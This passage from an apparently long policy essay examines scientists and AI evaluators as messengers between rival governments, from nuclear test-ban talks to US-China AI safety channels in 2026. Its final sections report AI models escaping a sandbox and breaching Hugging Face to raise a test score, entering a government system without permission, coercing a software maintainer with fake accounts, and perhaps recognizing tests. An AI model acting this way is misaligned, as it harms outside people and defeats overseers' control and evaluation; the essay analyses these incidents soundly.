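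Scientists who take part in unofficial dialogues usually favor cooperation, and officials know it. A suspicious government expects them to bring back good news about a rival, so it gives much more weight to their bad news. Meselson's findings carried that weight when he finally rejected the Soviet account of the Sverdlovsk deaths. A hawkish scientist who returned from Beijing reassured would be even more persuasive, but few hawks want to spend their time on such trips.

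The advisers in Calvert's model have no aims of their own. Kydd (2003) points out in *Which Side Are You On?* that they recommend each course with fixed probabilities, so the model leaves no room for lying. Real advisers have careers to think about. For *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) interviewed more than 50 American foreign policy and national security professionals and surveyed nearly 500 about China. They found a wider range of opinion than critics of Washington had feared, but many participants complained of "hawkflation" or "groupthink", and about a quarter of those surveyed reported professional pressure. An official should discount a gloomy report on China if its author would have written it whatever she had found.

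A like-minded adviser may also know less. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult an adviser who shares her politics, a better informed expert with a stronger bias, or both. As the expert's bias grows, the leader may first dismiss the like-minded adviser, because that helps keep the expert truthful. If the bias grows further, she replaces the expert. By this reasoning, a government might still listen to a scientist with excellent contacts in Chinese laboratories who is somewhat too fond of cooperation, but not to one whose bias is much stronger.

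### What voters accept from hawks and doves

Voters have the same difficulty with their leaders. They know less about a foreign rival than a president does, so when he seeks better relations with one, they have to guess whether he is acting on the facts or on his own leanings. This is why people say that only Nixon could go to China. Richard Nixon had made his name as an anti-communist, so voters could not easily attribute his 1972 visit to softness on communism.

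Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, tested this idea with survey experiments on Americans. They had described one of the experiments for general readers (Mattes and Weeks 2018). In April and May 2017, a representative sample of 1,200 US citizens read about a fictional President Richards, in office in 2027 during high tension with China in the Arctic. The researchers randomly described him as a hawk or a dove, and as a Republican or a Democrat. Half the respondents read that he had withdrawn troops and canceled military exercises there, and the rest read that he had changed nothing.

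The friendly gesture was unpopular whoever made it, but it raised disapproval by 35 percentage points for a dove and only 12 for a hawk. Respondents then learned how China had reacted. If China took advantage, both kinds of president lost support, the dove more than the hawk. If China responded in a friendly way, the hawk gained support, but the dove still lost some.

Respondents were more confident that a friendly policy served the country when a hawk chose it, as Calvert's logic predicts. They also thought better of a conciliatory hawk because he now seemed moderate, a reason unrelated to information about China. The experiment measured approval of a president, so it shows only indirectly how an official would treat a scientist's report. But it suggests that scientists who convince a well-known hawk will get further in Washington than those who convince someone who already supports their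 cause.

The advantage may not exist in Beijing. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that it depends on elections. An unelected leader does not need to convince voters, and the senior figures who might remove him usually know enough about foreign affairs to judge for themselves, so a dove in that position can act on his wish for a deal. Goldfien compares the end of the Cold War with the peace between Egypt and Israel in the late 1970s. Reagan made peace with Gorbachev, and Menachem Begin with Anwar Sadat. In each case the elected leader was a hawk who found his unelected partner's dovishness appealing.

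Two famous successes are not enough to estimate how often such pairs fail. But if Goldfien is right, American scientists need the support of a hawk who can persuade the public to accept restraint, while Chinese scientists with the same message need the support of a senior figure who already wants it.

A hawk who reaches out to a rival also warrants caution. Goldfien notes that a leader from a hawkish party moves toward the political center by doing so, which may win him votes. A president seeking reelection could therefore make peace for reasons that have little to do with the rival's intentions.

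### Why a peacemaker may not be believed

A go-between may have to convince a foreign government as well as her own. Kydd's 2003 model concerns mediators who tell one side how ready the other is to fight. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig sent an envoy to warn the Argentine leader, Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would go to war. Galtieri replied, "The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig sympathized with Britain and would have had reason to give the same warning even if he thought Britain was bluffing.

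Kydd contrasts this with Kosovo in 1999. The Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin told the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to take the threat of a NATO ground invasion seriously, and Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. Russia was on Serbia's side and did not want to frighten it into surrendering needlessly. Kydd acknowledges a rival account, in which Russia had stopped backing Milosevic and the invasion threat mattered little.

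A neutral mediator would not necessarily do better than Haig. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mediator loses 10 if war breaks out. If she advises a government to stand firm, the chance of war is 60 percent when its rival is determined and 20 percent when it is not. If she persuades the government to make a concession, there is no war. A mediator who doesn't care about the concession will always call the rival determined, because persuading the government to concede makes war less likely in both cases. The government can work this out, so it ignores her.

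Now suppose the mediator also loses 4 whenever the government makes a concession. If the rival is determined, she would lose 6 on average when the government stands firm, so she recommends the concession. If the rival is not determined, she would lose only 2, so she recommends standing firm. Her advice is useful because she partly shares the government's dislike of making concessions.

For scientists, the more important question is usually whether a rival will return restraint or exploit it. Kydd (2006) examined mediators who try to build trust that a rival will return it. *The Honest Broker* (Kydd 2005), an earlier draft, sets out the reasoning in full. The mediator knows something about each side's past conduct and can vouch for that side or warn against it.

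Suppose Washington will hold back if the mediator vouches for Beijing. Beijing will reciprocate 80 percent of the time if her information about it is favorable, and 30 percent if it is unfavorable. If she cares only about cooperation, she gains 1 if both countries hold back and nothing otherwise. Vouching is then worth 0.8 or 0.3 to her on average, and a warning is worth 0, so she vouches for Beijing whatever she knows, and Washington again has no reason to listen.

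She becomes believable if she would hate to see Washington cheated. Suppose she loses 2 when that happens. Vouching is then worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 if her information is good and 0.3 − 0.7 × 2 = −1.1 if it is bad, so she vouches only in the first case. But if she valued peace at 5 instead of 1, vouching on bad information would be worth 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 2 = 0.1, and she would again vouch for everyone. Kydd concludes that the people who care most about avoiding war are the least able to prevent it by giving assurances.

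Kydd's two models seem to disagree about bias, mostly because they give the mediator different tasks. In the first, she advises one government about its rival. She has to favor the government she advises, and she needs to mind only if that government is cheated. Kydd notes that a mediator biased toward one side can honestly tell that side about the other. In the second, she has to build trust in both directions, so she must convince each government that she would mind if the other cheated it. A mediator who favors either side cannot do this.

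### Whether scientists fit these models

Officials in Washington may doubt what an American scientist tells them about Beijing, even though she would suffer along with everyone else if China took advantage of American restraint. They may suspect that she fears the technology itself much more than she fears being cheated. For example, a physicist who thinks a nuclear war would end civilization may honestly believe Soviet assurances, but she would have a motive to pass them on even if she didn't believe them.

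A mediator also needs to know something that a government did not choose to tell her. Kydd points out that she adds nothing if she only repeats what it said, because a government that would bluff to its rival would also bluff to her. People who know a foreign country that well have often spent years among its officials or scientists and may have come to share their outlook. Haig could judge well whether Britain would fight because he had dealt with British officials for so long, and Galtieri discounted what he said for the same reason.

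When the mediator is a scientist, the most questionable assumption is that she places no value on honesty for its own sake. Many scientists would be ashamed to vouch for something they doubted, even if some good might come of it. Most of the difficulty would disappear if officials could be sure that a particular scientist felt this way. They can't observe this directly, but they can look for evidence of it in her record.

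Concern for her reputation can therefore keep a mediator honest even if she lacks the right motives. In a version of Kydd's model with many rounds, nobody hires a mediator again once she has vouched for someone who then cheats. A mildly biased mediator, or one who cares only about cooperation, may then tell the truth to protect her future work. Medieval merchants relied on something similar when they asked private judges at fairs whether a stranger had honored past contracts. Kydd doubts that concern for reputation restrained President Bill Clinton at the Israeli-Palestinian peace talks at Camp David in 2000, because success would have brought him a huge reward and he had little prospect of another such chance.

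A scientist who expects to attend the same exchange for 20 years has more to lose by deceiving people than a politician near the end of his term. But she loses it only if somebody discovers the deception, and at Sverdlovsk that took more than a decade. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that mediators from democracies are more credible partly because their press is more likely to expose them. The same reasoning favors scientists from open countries, at least on subjects journalists can investigate.

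### The Geneva experts and the data that followed

Governments have sometimes tried to get around these problems by appointing scientists to settle the facts together. In July 1958 experts from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva to decide whether anyone could police a ban on nuclear tests. James Fisk of Bell Laboratories led the Western team, and the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet one. After seven weeks they agreed on a network of about 170 land stations and ten ships, with inspections of suspicious events. They thought this system would have a good chance of identifying underground explosions as small as about 5 kilotons. The next day President Dwight Eisenhower offered to negotiate a ban.

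The estimate for underground tests depended heavily on one small American explosion, Rainier, in 1957. In October 1958, after the experts had reported, the United States fired several more in the Hardtack II series, and their seismic signals were weaker than the experts had expected from Rainier. A bomb of a given size would therefore resemble a smaller earthquake, and because smaller earthquakes are much more common, the same network would leave many more events unexplained.

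The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records a meeting where American officials discussed the findings. Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, presented them, and Fisk called the new data considerably more reliable than the Rainier data behind the experts' report. By Calvert's reasoning, Fisk was a very good witness because he was undermining an agreement he had negotiated.

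When the Americans presented the data in January 1959, Soviet negotiators accused them of going back on the agreement and refused for months to discuss it. The American memorandum may help explain their suspicion. At the same meeting, officials considered how the talks might fail, and heard that the United States would look far better if the talks broke down over controls than over the link to disarmament. The weaker signals were real, but they also gave anyone in Washington who wanted to leave the talks a respectable reason to do so.

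Another technical group met late that year and ended in open disagreement, after which Eisenhower complained of "politically guided" Soviet experts. The 1958 agreement had mattered because governments had appointed the experts who wrote it and then based a negotiation on their findings. For the same reason, neither side could treat a revision as an ordinary correction. If academics had written the report privately, they could have published new figures the next year with much less controversy, though Eisenhower might not have offered to negotiate based on it.

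### Three inspections or eight

By late 1962 the argument was about how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit the Soviet Union to check suspicious tremors. In December, Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy that he would accept two or three visits, believing that this met the American terms. He understood that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that two to four would be enough.

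Kennedy replied that there seemed to have been a misunderstanding. Dean said he had mentioned only eight to ten inspections, already a large reduction from the 12 to 20 Washington had previously wanted. Kennedy had hoped for a similar concession from Moscow. According to later American accounts, Wiesner, by then the president's science adviser, had also suggested to Soviet scientists that an offer of a few inspections could open the way to a compromise. The Soviet side apparently mistook a suggested opening offer for a number Washington would accept.

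In April 1963 Khrushchev angrily told the American editor Norman Cousins that he had persuaded his colleagues to agree to three inspections, only for the Americans to ask for eight and make him look foolish. Washington came down to seven, but Moscow would not go above three. That summer the two governments and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

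There were other obstacles. Khrushchev suspected that inspectors would be spies, and Kennedy would have struggled to get a treaty with so few inspections through the Senate. But the misunderstanding led Khrushchev to use up goodwill on a figure nobody in Washington had authorized. Dean and Wiesner could do this damage because they held official posts. If a university physicist had mentioned three inspections, Kuznetsov would probably have asked the American government whether it agreed.

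### Twenty years of seismology

The Group of Scientific Experts, which Sweden proposed and the Geneva disarmament conference set up in 1976, avoided both problems. Governments nominated its members, including Americans and Soviets, and asked them how countries could exchange seismic data. The members were not to judge whether the resulting system would be good enough to enforce a treaty.

Because its task was so narrow, the group could keep meeting after American, British and Soviet talks on a complete test ban lapsed in 1980. It also tested its ideas in trials in 1984 and 1991, in which dozens of countries sent data to shared centers and the seismologists found out what failed. By the time a third, larger trial began in 1995, while diplomats were negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the scientists had spent years finding the kind of error that embarrassed their predecessors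 in 1959. That trial became the starting point for the treaty's monitoring network.

The group did not bring about the treaty, which became possible only after the Cold War ended. Its work also could not settle the political argument. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, after opponents argued, among other things, that a determined country could still hide small tests.

### Moniz and Salehi

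In early 2015, talks on Iran's nuclear program were stuck on technical questions, such as how many uranium-enriching centrifuges Iran could keep. Iran brought in Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of its atomic energy organization, and in response the United States sent its energy secretary, the physicist Ernest Moniz. Salehi had earned a doctorate in nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1970s, when Moniz was a young professor there, but the two had not known each other.

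Moniz and Salehi got on well but did not have to rely on that. Moniz could send an Iranian proposal to the American nuclear laboratories to find out whether it would leave Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Salehi could tell him what Iran's engineers would accept. The agreement reached that July gave Iran relief from sanctions. In return, Iran removed about two thirds of its installed centrifuges, gave up most of its enriched uranium and let in inspectors who could check its restraint.

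Moniz then had to persuade Congress, where his expertise made little difference to opponents. Many objected to things he had not negotiated, such as Iran's missiles, or to the dates when limits would expire. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly found Iran in compliance. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. In 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and United Nations sanctions came back into force.

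The Iran nuclear deal collapsed because Trump thought it was a bad one even if Iran kept to it, not because of the physicists' calculations. Moniz could not have answered that objection with his knowledge of centrifuges.

### What an official post adds and what it costs

These messengers differed in what they knew, what they could commit their governments to and how free they were to speak.

| Messenger | Knowledge | Authority | Independence |
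|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva experts, 1958 | Expert, but with very little test data | To agree on technical findings | Low, since governments chose them and used their report |
| Dean and Wiesner, 1962 | Close to their own president's thinking | Senior posts, but no mandate for three inspections | Low |
| Group of Scientific Experts | Based on 20 years of work and large trials | To design and test data exchange | Moderate, within a narrow task |
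| Moniz and Salehi, 2015 | Expert, with national laboratories behind them | To work out terms their leaders could accept | Low |
| Von Hippel and colleagues, 1980s | Strong on physics, weak on Soviet secrets | None | High |

A rival government takes a scientist seriously when his own government has authorized him to speak for it. Velikhov could listen with interest to von Hippel's ideas about tanks but could not treat them as an American offer, whereas Salehi could treat what Moniz told him as close to one. That authority also makes casual remarks dangerous, as Dean found, so an official messenger has to speak carefully and keep an agreed record. This makes it harder to try out an idea that neither government has approved.

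Official scientists also have access to secret information. Moniz's advisers had spent their careers on nuclear weapons, and intelligence agencies could tell him whether what he heard from Salehi matched what they knew. This partly meets Kydd's requirement that a mediator have her own information. But an official scientist cannot explain everything she knows to her foreign counterpart, who may wonder what she is leaving out. Nor can she easily admit a weakness in her own country's position. The counterpart also has reason to suspect, sometimes correctly, that she is collecting intelligence as well as exchanging views.

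An official can also follow a proposal through. Moniz took his from a hotel conference room to the laboratories, the president and the Senate. An outsider has to persuade someone else to take a proposal to each of them, and will often not learn where it stopped. But as an outsider, von Hippel could publicly oppose Reagan's missile defense plans while discussing them with Soviet scientists, which an energy secretary would have had to resign for doing.

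Officials also leave office when their governments do. Moniz was out of office by the time Trump withdrew from the Iran agreement, and his link to the president who had signed it would not have helped him win Trump's trust. An independent scientist can keep her foreign contacts through several administrations, although she will have to persuade each new one to listen to her. Many of the seismologists worked for governments, but in technical institutes that new ministers had little reason to disturb, and their group kept meeting under five American presidents.

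## Frontier lab researchers or government AI evaluators as messengers

Most of the scientists in the nuclear cases worked for governments or universities. In AI, many of the people who know the technology best work for companies that compete to sell it, so a minister who asks one of them to assess a Chinese warning is asking someone with a commercial interest. Government evaluators have less to gain, but they need the companies' permission to test models and see only what the companies agree to show them.

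### The case for lab researchers

Researchers at a frontier lab usually learn what a new model can do before anyone else. They can then add a safeguard, retrain the model or press their managers to delay its release, whereas an outside tester can only recommend these steps. They also understand the model in more depth. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of reports from an AI conference in Shanghai that July, points out that serious testers need to examine a model's internal workings and saved versions from its training, and to know how safety training has changed its abilities, as well as put questions to the finished model. People who build such models learn much of this as they work.

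In July 2026, employees of American AI companies used that standing to make an unusual public request, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing the automated development of AI. The companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and the signatories saw "a real risk" that AI abilities would then grow faster than people can understand or control them. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

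The statement had 1,171 signatories in late July, and Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,300 in September. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that they wanted to be able to slow down later, with support from a third party, but did not want a pause.

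The signatories' careers, and in many cases presumably their savings, depend on rapid progress in AI. Their warning should therefore persuade an official more than the same warning from a lifelong critic of the industry, just as good news about a rival is more convincing from a hawk. But they risked little by signing, since two of the leading employers agreed with them and nobody had to slow down yet.

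The statement also contains no assessment of China. Its signatories warn that the technology is dangerous, and their warning can still matter, because a government that fears the race itself needs less confidence in its rival before holding back. But a thousand signatures from American companies are not evidence about whether Beijing would hold back if Washington did.

### Why governments discount what the labs tell them

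American lab leaders have had little success in persuading Beijing. In September, Amodei proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier", which he said would require cooperation with China. Lian Jye Su, an industry analyst at Omdia, called China "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms (The News International, *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*, 2026). *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites Chinese experts who think that both sides of the American debate over slowing down aim to contain China.

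State media choose which experts to quote, so such articles are poor evidence of what Chinese specialists think in private. Gao Wen's view is more telling because he sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy. At a forum in Hong Kong on December 2, Gao said that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict AI "simply because of one concern or another". Faisal (2026) relays these remarks from the South China Morning Post in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*. Gao accepted rules meant to make AI systems trustworthy but objected to holding back the technology as a whole.

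Amodei's proposal fits Beijing's existing suspicion that American talk of AI safety is meant to preserve an American lead. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), also in Global Times, quotes President Trump as saying that month, when asked whether the industry should slow down, that the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way. The employees' statement can be read the same way, since it addresses only the US government, the 20 people named at the top of the list are all at American companies, and one Anthropic employee added a comment about "the liberties of the free world".

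The two countries' labs, or their governments on their behalf, also accuse each other of theft. The main dispute is about distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another company's model. Americans complain that Chinese labs copy their models this way. In August, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily replied in *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026) that Washington distills Chinese models while blaming China. Amid these accusations, an American researcher who describes in detail how a model behaves may be helping a competitor copy it, and a Chinese colleague who asks for such details may look like a spy.

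Company researchers cannot settle the matter by showing their models to foreign counterparts. Anthropic would not let a Chinese think tank use Mythos, and the Commerce Department's June export order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, another Anthropic model. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the two governments' institutions for AI safety, says officials feared foreign adversaries would get around Fable 5's safeguards.

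Chinese researchers argue that nobody can properly assess a system's safety without access to it. They have a point, since Triolo makes much the same argument about testing in general. But a model that finds unknown flaws in other people's software is also a weapon, and anyone who has it for testing can also use it for other purposes. Asia Society notes that the Chinese argument can easily sound like a demand for sensitive technology in Washington.

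Frontier labs look less independent to people abroad when they cooperate with their own government. Since April 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment to find out whether the models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. This testing is sensible, but according to Asia Society, such close cooperation strengthens a belief in Beijing that the American labs are becoming part of the national-security state.

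Anthropic's researchers also have trouble in Washington, where the company has been in dispute with the Department of War and with David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. If one of them returned from Shanghai with a true and important message, the American government could suspect her of working against it, even though her Chinese hosts had suspected her of working for it.

Antitrust law adds another difficulty. On September 18, 2026, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce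 raised the question with antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Even if the suit fails, it gives company lawyers a reason to keep researchers from discussing joint limits with any other lab, Chinese or American. It also reduces what a lab can offer. A lab can promise to hold back its own model, but a Chinese official will want to know what the lab's American competitors would do, and the lab cannot find out without legal risk.

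Chinese lab researchers would face some of the same problems, and they may know less about their government's plans than an American would assume. In Shanghai, lab leaders told Graylin that they were under no government pressure to stop publishing their models' weights. That same month, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models. Graylin suggests that the labs may not have heard yet, officials may disagree, or the planned restriction may be narrower than it sounds. If the labs had not heard, an American who asked a Chinese lab leader about Beijing's intentions would have received a sincere but misleading answer.

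### The case for government evaluators

Government evaluators have no model to sell. Asia Society considers CAISI to have more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the US government. CAISI has testing arrangements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI, so it can compare unreleased models that these companies would not show each other. It can therefore tell a minister whether a danger comes from one company's mistake or appears in every advanced model, which a researcher at a single lab often cannot.

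Evaluators can also compare their work across a border without exchanging closed models. The two sides would agree on a pool of test tasks, and each would run tasks from it on a model whose weights anyone can download, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Suppose each side draws 200 tasks at random and the model can solve 30 percent of the pool. Chance could easily produce scores of 27 percent in one country and 34 percent in the other. A difference of more than about nine points would suggest that the two teams were testing differently, and they could look for the reason.

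Once the teams' results matched, each team could test its own country's closed models at home and report the scores. The other side could not check the scores directly, but it would know what they meant and that the people reporting them were competent. It could also ask for details that would be tedious to invent.

This exchange would currently benefit China more than the United States. Leading Chinese labs publish their weights, so CAISI can test many of their best models without permission, while Chinese evaluators need permission to study the strongest American ones. If Beijing restricted exports of its most advanced models, American evaluators would lose this advantage and have a new reason to talk to their Chinese counterparts.

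The subject suits China better too. Graylin found Chinese participants uninterested in proposals about AI escaping human control, but several voiced unprompted support for an international safety evaluation standard modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's work. Gao's distinction between making systems trustworthy and slowing development also supports this view. An evaluator who proposes a common test of whether AI models can help with biological weapons is asking for something influential people in Beijing already say they want, and she need not mention pacing.

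Access to weapons knowledge is another reason to prefer officials as messengers. A company researcher may not know which answers would help someone build a nuclear device, and could not discuss them freely in any case. Scientists at the American nuclear laboratories do know, and they have run classified tests on AI models for more than two years. Asia Society's analysts think that biological, radiological and nuclear misuse may be the easiest subject on which the two governments could begin a technical exchange, because neither wants third parties to gain these abilities. They are less hopeful about cyberattacks, because recent Chinese operations against American infrastructure have made the subject very sensitive.

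### CAISI's weak position in 2026

CAISI has the expertise, but its agreements with the labs are voluntary, it issues no licenses, and it cannot block a release. If a Chinese evaluator asked whether Washington would stop an American model that failed a joint test, a truthful CAISI scientist would have to say that she could only recommend stopping it.

Her employer's political standing has also been poor. In April 2026, the White House forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started, because he had previously worked at Anthropic. The Commerce Department replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. In June, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Asia Society, administration officials told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations while they implemented a new executive order.

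The Burns affair suggests that it is hard to find evaluators who are both expert and independent. Many of the best candidates for CAISI have worked at a lab, because helping to build a frontier model is a good way to learn how such models work. A White House that disqualifies them will get evaluators who know less. But if it ignored their connection to a lab altogether, officials and foreigners could reasonably wonder whether CAISI judged some companies more leniently than others.

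The June order may make CAISI less useful abroad, even if it gives CAISI more influence at home. Under the order, the national-security agencies, in coordination with CAISI, will develop a classified test of how well a model can carry out or assist cyberattacks. The agencies will use the test to decide which models count as "covered", and developers are encouraged to give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before release. A CAISI scientist could know exactly which results worry the US government and be forbidden to tell her Chinese counterpart.

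Chinese evaluators have their own reasons to be wary of CAISI. It assesses Chinese models for the American government, and Asia Society's analysts think these sometimes politicized assessments make it an awkward diplomatic partner. It also belongs to the Commerce Department, which administers American export controls. In 2025 the department put one of CnAISDA's members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on its Entity List, which restricts what Americans may sell to the foreign organizations it names.

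Official talks also look like a chance to gather intelligence. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials valued the talks for what Washington could learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument may win over hawks in Congress, but it is less likely to encourage a Chinese evaluator to speak openly about which safeguards fail.

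### Who evaluates models in China

CnAISDA represents China abroad, but its members do the testing. They include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and two bodies connected to the industry ministry. An American agency therefore has no obvious partner, since CnAISDA can speak for its members but has no test results of its own. Asia Society's analysts hope that the official dialogue will push China to concentrate testing in a few members with more power.

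The Shanghai AI Laboratory is the strongest candidate. It trains large models and runs OpenCompass, a system for testing models on hundreds of benchmarks. But it is a developer and a commercial operation as well as a state-supported research institute, so it might one day have to judge its competitors. Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand to see unreleased models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that regulators' approval of a model depends on its findings.

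The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has the power that CAISI lacks. It runs a mandatory registration system for generative AI services, which requires security assessments from developers of large language models. But the CAC mostly looks for politically sensitive content. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators said that "safety" in practice means security and control of information, and Chinese labs generally treat safety as a rule to comply with.

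Chinese official thinking has begun to broaden. A framework that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in September 2025 covers loss of control as well as misuse for cyberattacks and weapons, and grades risks by severity. Triolo thought that views on safety at the Shanghai conference had changed a good deal in a year. Graylin attended the same conference but gives a rather different impression of it, perhaps because he writes mostly about companies and regulators, while Triolo writes mostly about research institutes. If both are right, Americans who want to discuss catastrophic risks in China will find better-informed listeners at the institutes than at most Chinese labs. In the United States, the labs are at least as well informed as CAISI.

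### The expertise-authority gap

Xiao's "expertise-authority gap" lies between government and outside companies and universities. Asia Society's analysts find a similar gap inside each government, where the bodies that know most about testing AI models often lack the power to regulate them, and the agencies with that power often cannot judge a frontier model. The analysts divide the work into five functions: testing models, reviewing them for national security, weighing the effect on industry, dealing with foreign governments and making the political decision. No agency in either country performs all five.

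Suppose a Shanghai evaluator tells a CAISI scientist that a Chinese lab has shelved a dangerous model. The CAISI scientist can judge whether the technical details make sense. She reports to the Commerce Department, where other officials are working on chip controls. The National Security Agency will want to compare the claim with its own intelligence. The National Cyber Director's office has been trying to lead on frontier models, while the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, leads the talks with China but has only a small staff for the subject. Each can raise doubts, but none is clearly responsible for deciding what the United States should do in return.

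An American message has an equally long route to decision-makers in Beijing. The foreign ministry is its most visible recipient, but the ministry has no technical staff to assess a model and no power over the industry ministry, the CAC or the army. It relies on outside advisers such as Xue Lan, whose institute at Tsinghua supports its work. A warning sent through the CAC might do better, because Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on the party commission above it, and the analysts expect its threat assessments to reach the top leadership quickly. The CAC may therefore be the best place to start, though most foreign AI scientists have never dealt with it.

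The analysts argue that without suitable agencies, a leader's endorsement of talks produces "a channel rather than a process". They say this is why the 2024 Geneva talks did not survive the change of administration in Washington. They also accept that mistrust and rivalry remain fundamental, and it is hard to tell the two explanations apart. Governments can assemble experts quickly when their leaders want an answer, as they did for the 1958 conference on nuclear tests. The lack of suitable agencies for AI could therefore be a cause of slow progress or a sign that neither leader has yet made progress a priority.

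The evaluators have apparently not begun to close the gap by talking to each other. Before official AI talks resumed in September 2026, Asia Society's analysts wrote that American officials, including CAISI's, had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community, even at international meetings that both attended. Bessent expects an exchange on testing methods, which could change this, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted in mid-November that neither government had said who would staff the new incident channel. No meeting between CAISI and a Chinese evaluator is publicly known, though either side could have reasons to keep one quiet.

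### What the escaped agents revealed about each messenger

The events of 2026 partly show how labs and evaluators behave when they have bad news about themselves. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased system, had broken out of an isolated test environment. They reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw, then used stolen credentials and further exploits to break into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the models were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test.

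Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission. Fortune added that both companies were reportedly also working on more powerful models. OpenAI reported that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal exercise in June. The company had found no sign that the model reached individual patients' records.

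Such disclosures embarrass the company, invite lawsuits and regulation, and give competitors something to use against it. But a report is good evidence of candor only if a less candid company would have kept quiet. Suppose a Chinese official thinks an American lab is equally likely to be candid or secretive. A candid lab reports every accident, and a secretive one reports only those that would come out anyway. If 90 percent of accidents would come out anyway, a report raises the official's estimate of the chance that the lab is candid from 50 percent to only 53 percent. If 20 percent would, a report raises it to 83 percent.

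The Hugging Face breach is close to the first case. Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in, and it published its own account. The Australian incident would be better evidence of OpenAI's candor if the Australian authorities had not noticed it. Disclosing an accident that never left the company's own computers would be better evidence still, because nobody outside could have exposed it. Labs that want foreigners to believe them should therefore report their near misses as well as the accidents that made the news.

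Pausing training is a stronger act than publishing a report because companies that pause lose time in a race. But this restraint came from companies rather than a government, and outsiders could not check how much of the training had stopped or for how long.

These disclosures gave Beijing useful evidence that did not depend on trusting Washington. They showed that advanced models can attack outsiders without orders, which makes a careless race riskier for everyone. Hugging Face defended itself with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, after an American one refused to help with cyber defense. Kristy Loke, one of Graylin's co-authors, takes this as a sign that AI development is not simply zero-sum. But a Chinese general could conclude from the same facts that American models are now very good at breaking into computers and that China had better catch up.

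The best example from an evaluator is *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, in which the UK AI Security Institute described in October 2026 what had gone wrong in one of its own tests. In July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had run the test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. It reported that no harm had resulted.

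The institute then replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test. The model did not attack less often, although when asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. In its own published assessment, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

This is more persuasive than a lab's report on itself. The institute and the company have different interests, and the maintainer of the software project could have contradicted both. The account also embarrasses both organizations, so they are unlikely to have invented it together, though a skeptic in Beijing might still suspect them of coordinating because they are friendly. The institute also showed that it could publish bad news about its own test. CAISI's position is less secure, given the order it reportedly received in June, and no Chinese institute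 has a clear public mandate to do the same.

The incident also shows a limit on what evaluators can promise. In the institute's tests, the newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs also stated more often that the models were being tested. Good test results for these models could therefore mean that they behave better or that they have learned to recognize tests. An evaluator who reported such results to a foreign government would have to report that doubt as well.

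### How the messengers compare

The ratings below are judgments about late 2026, and several could change within months.

| | American lab researchers | CAISI | Chinese lab researchers | Chinese testing institutes |
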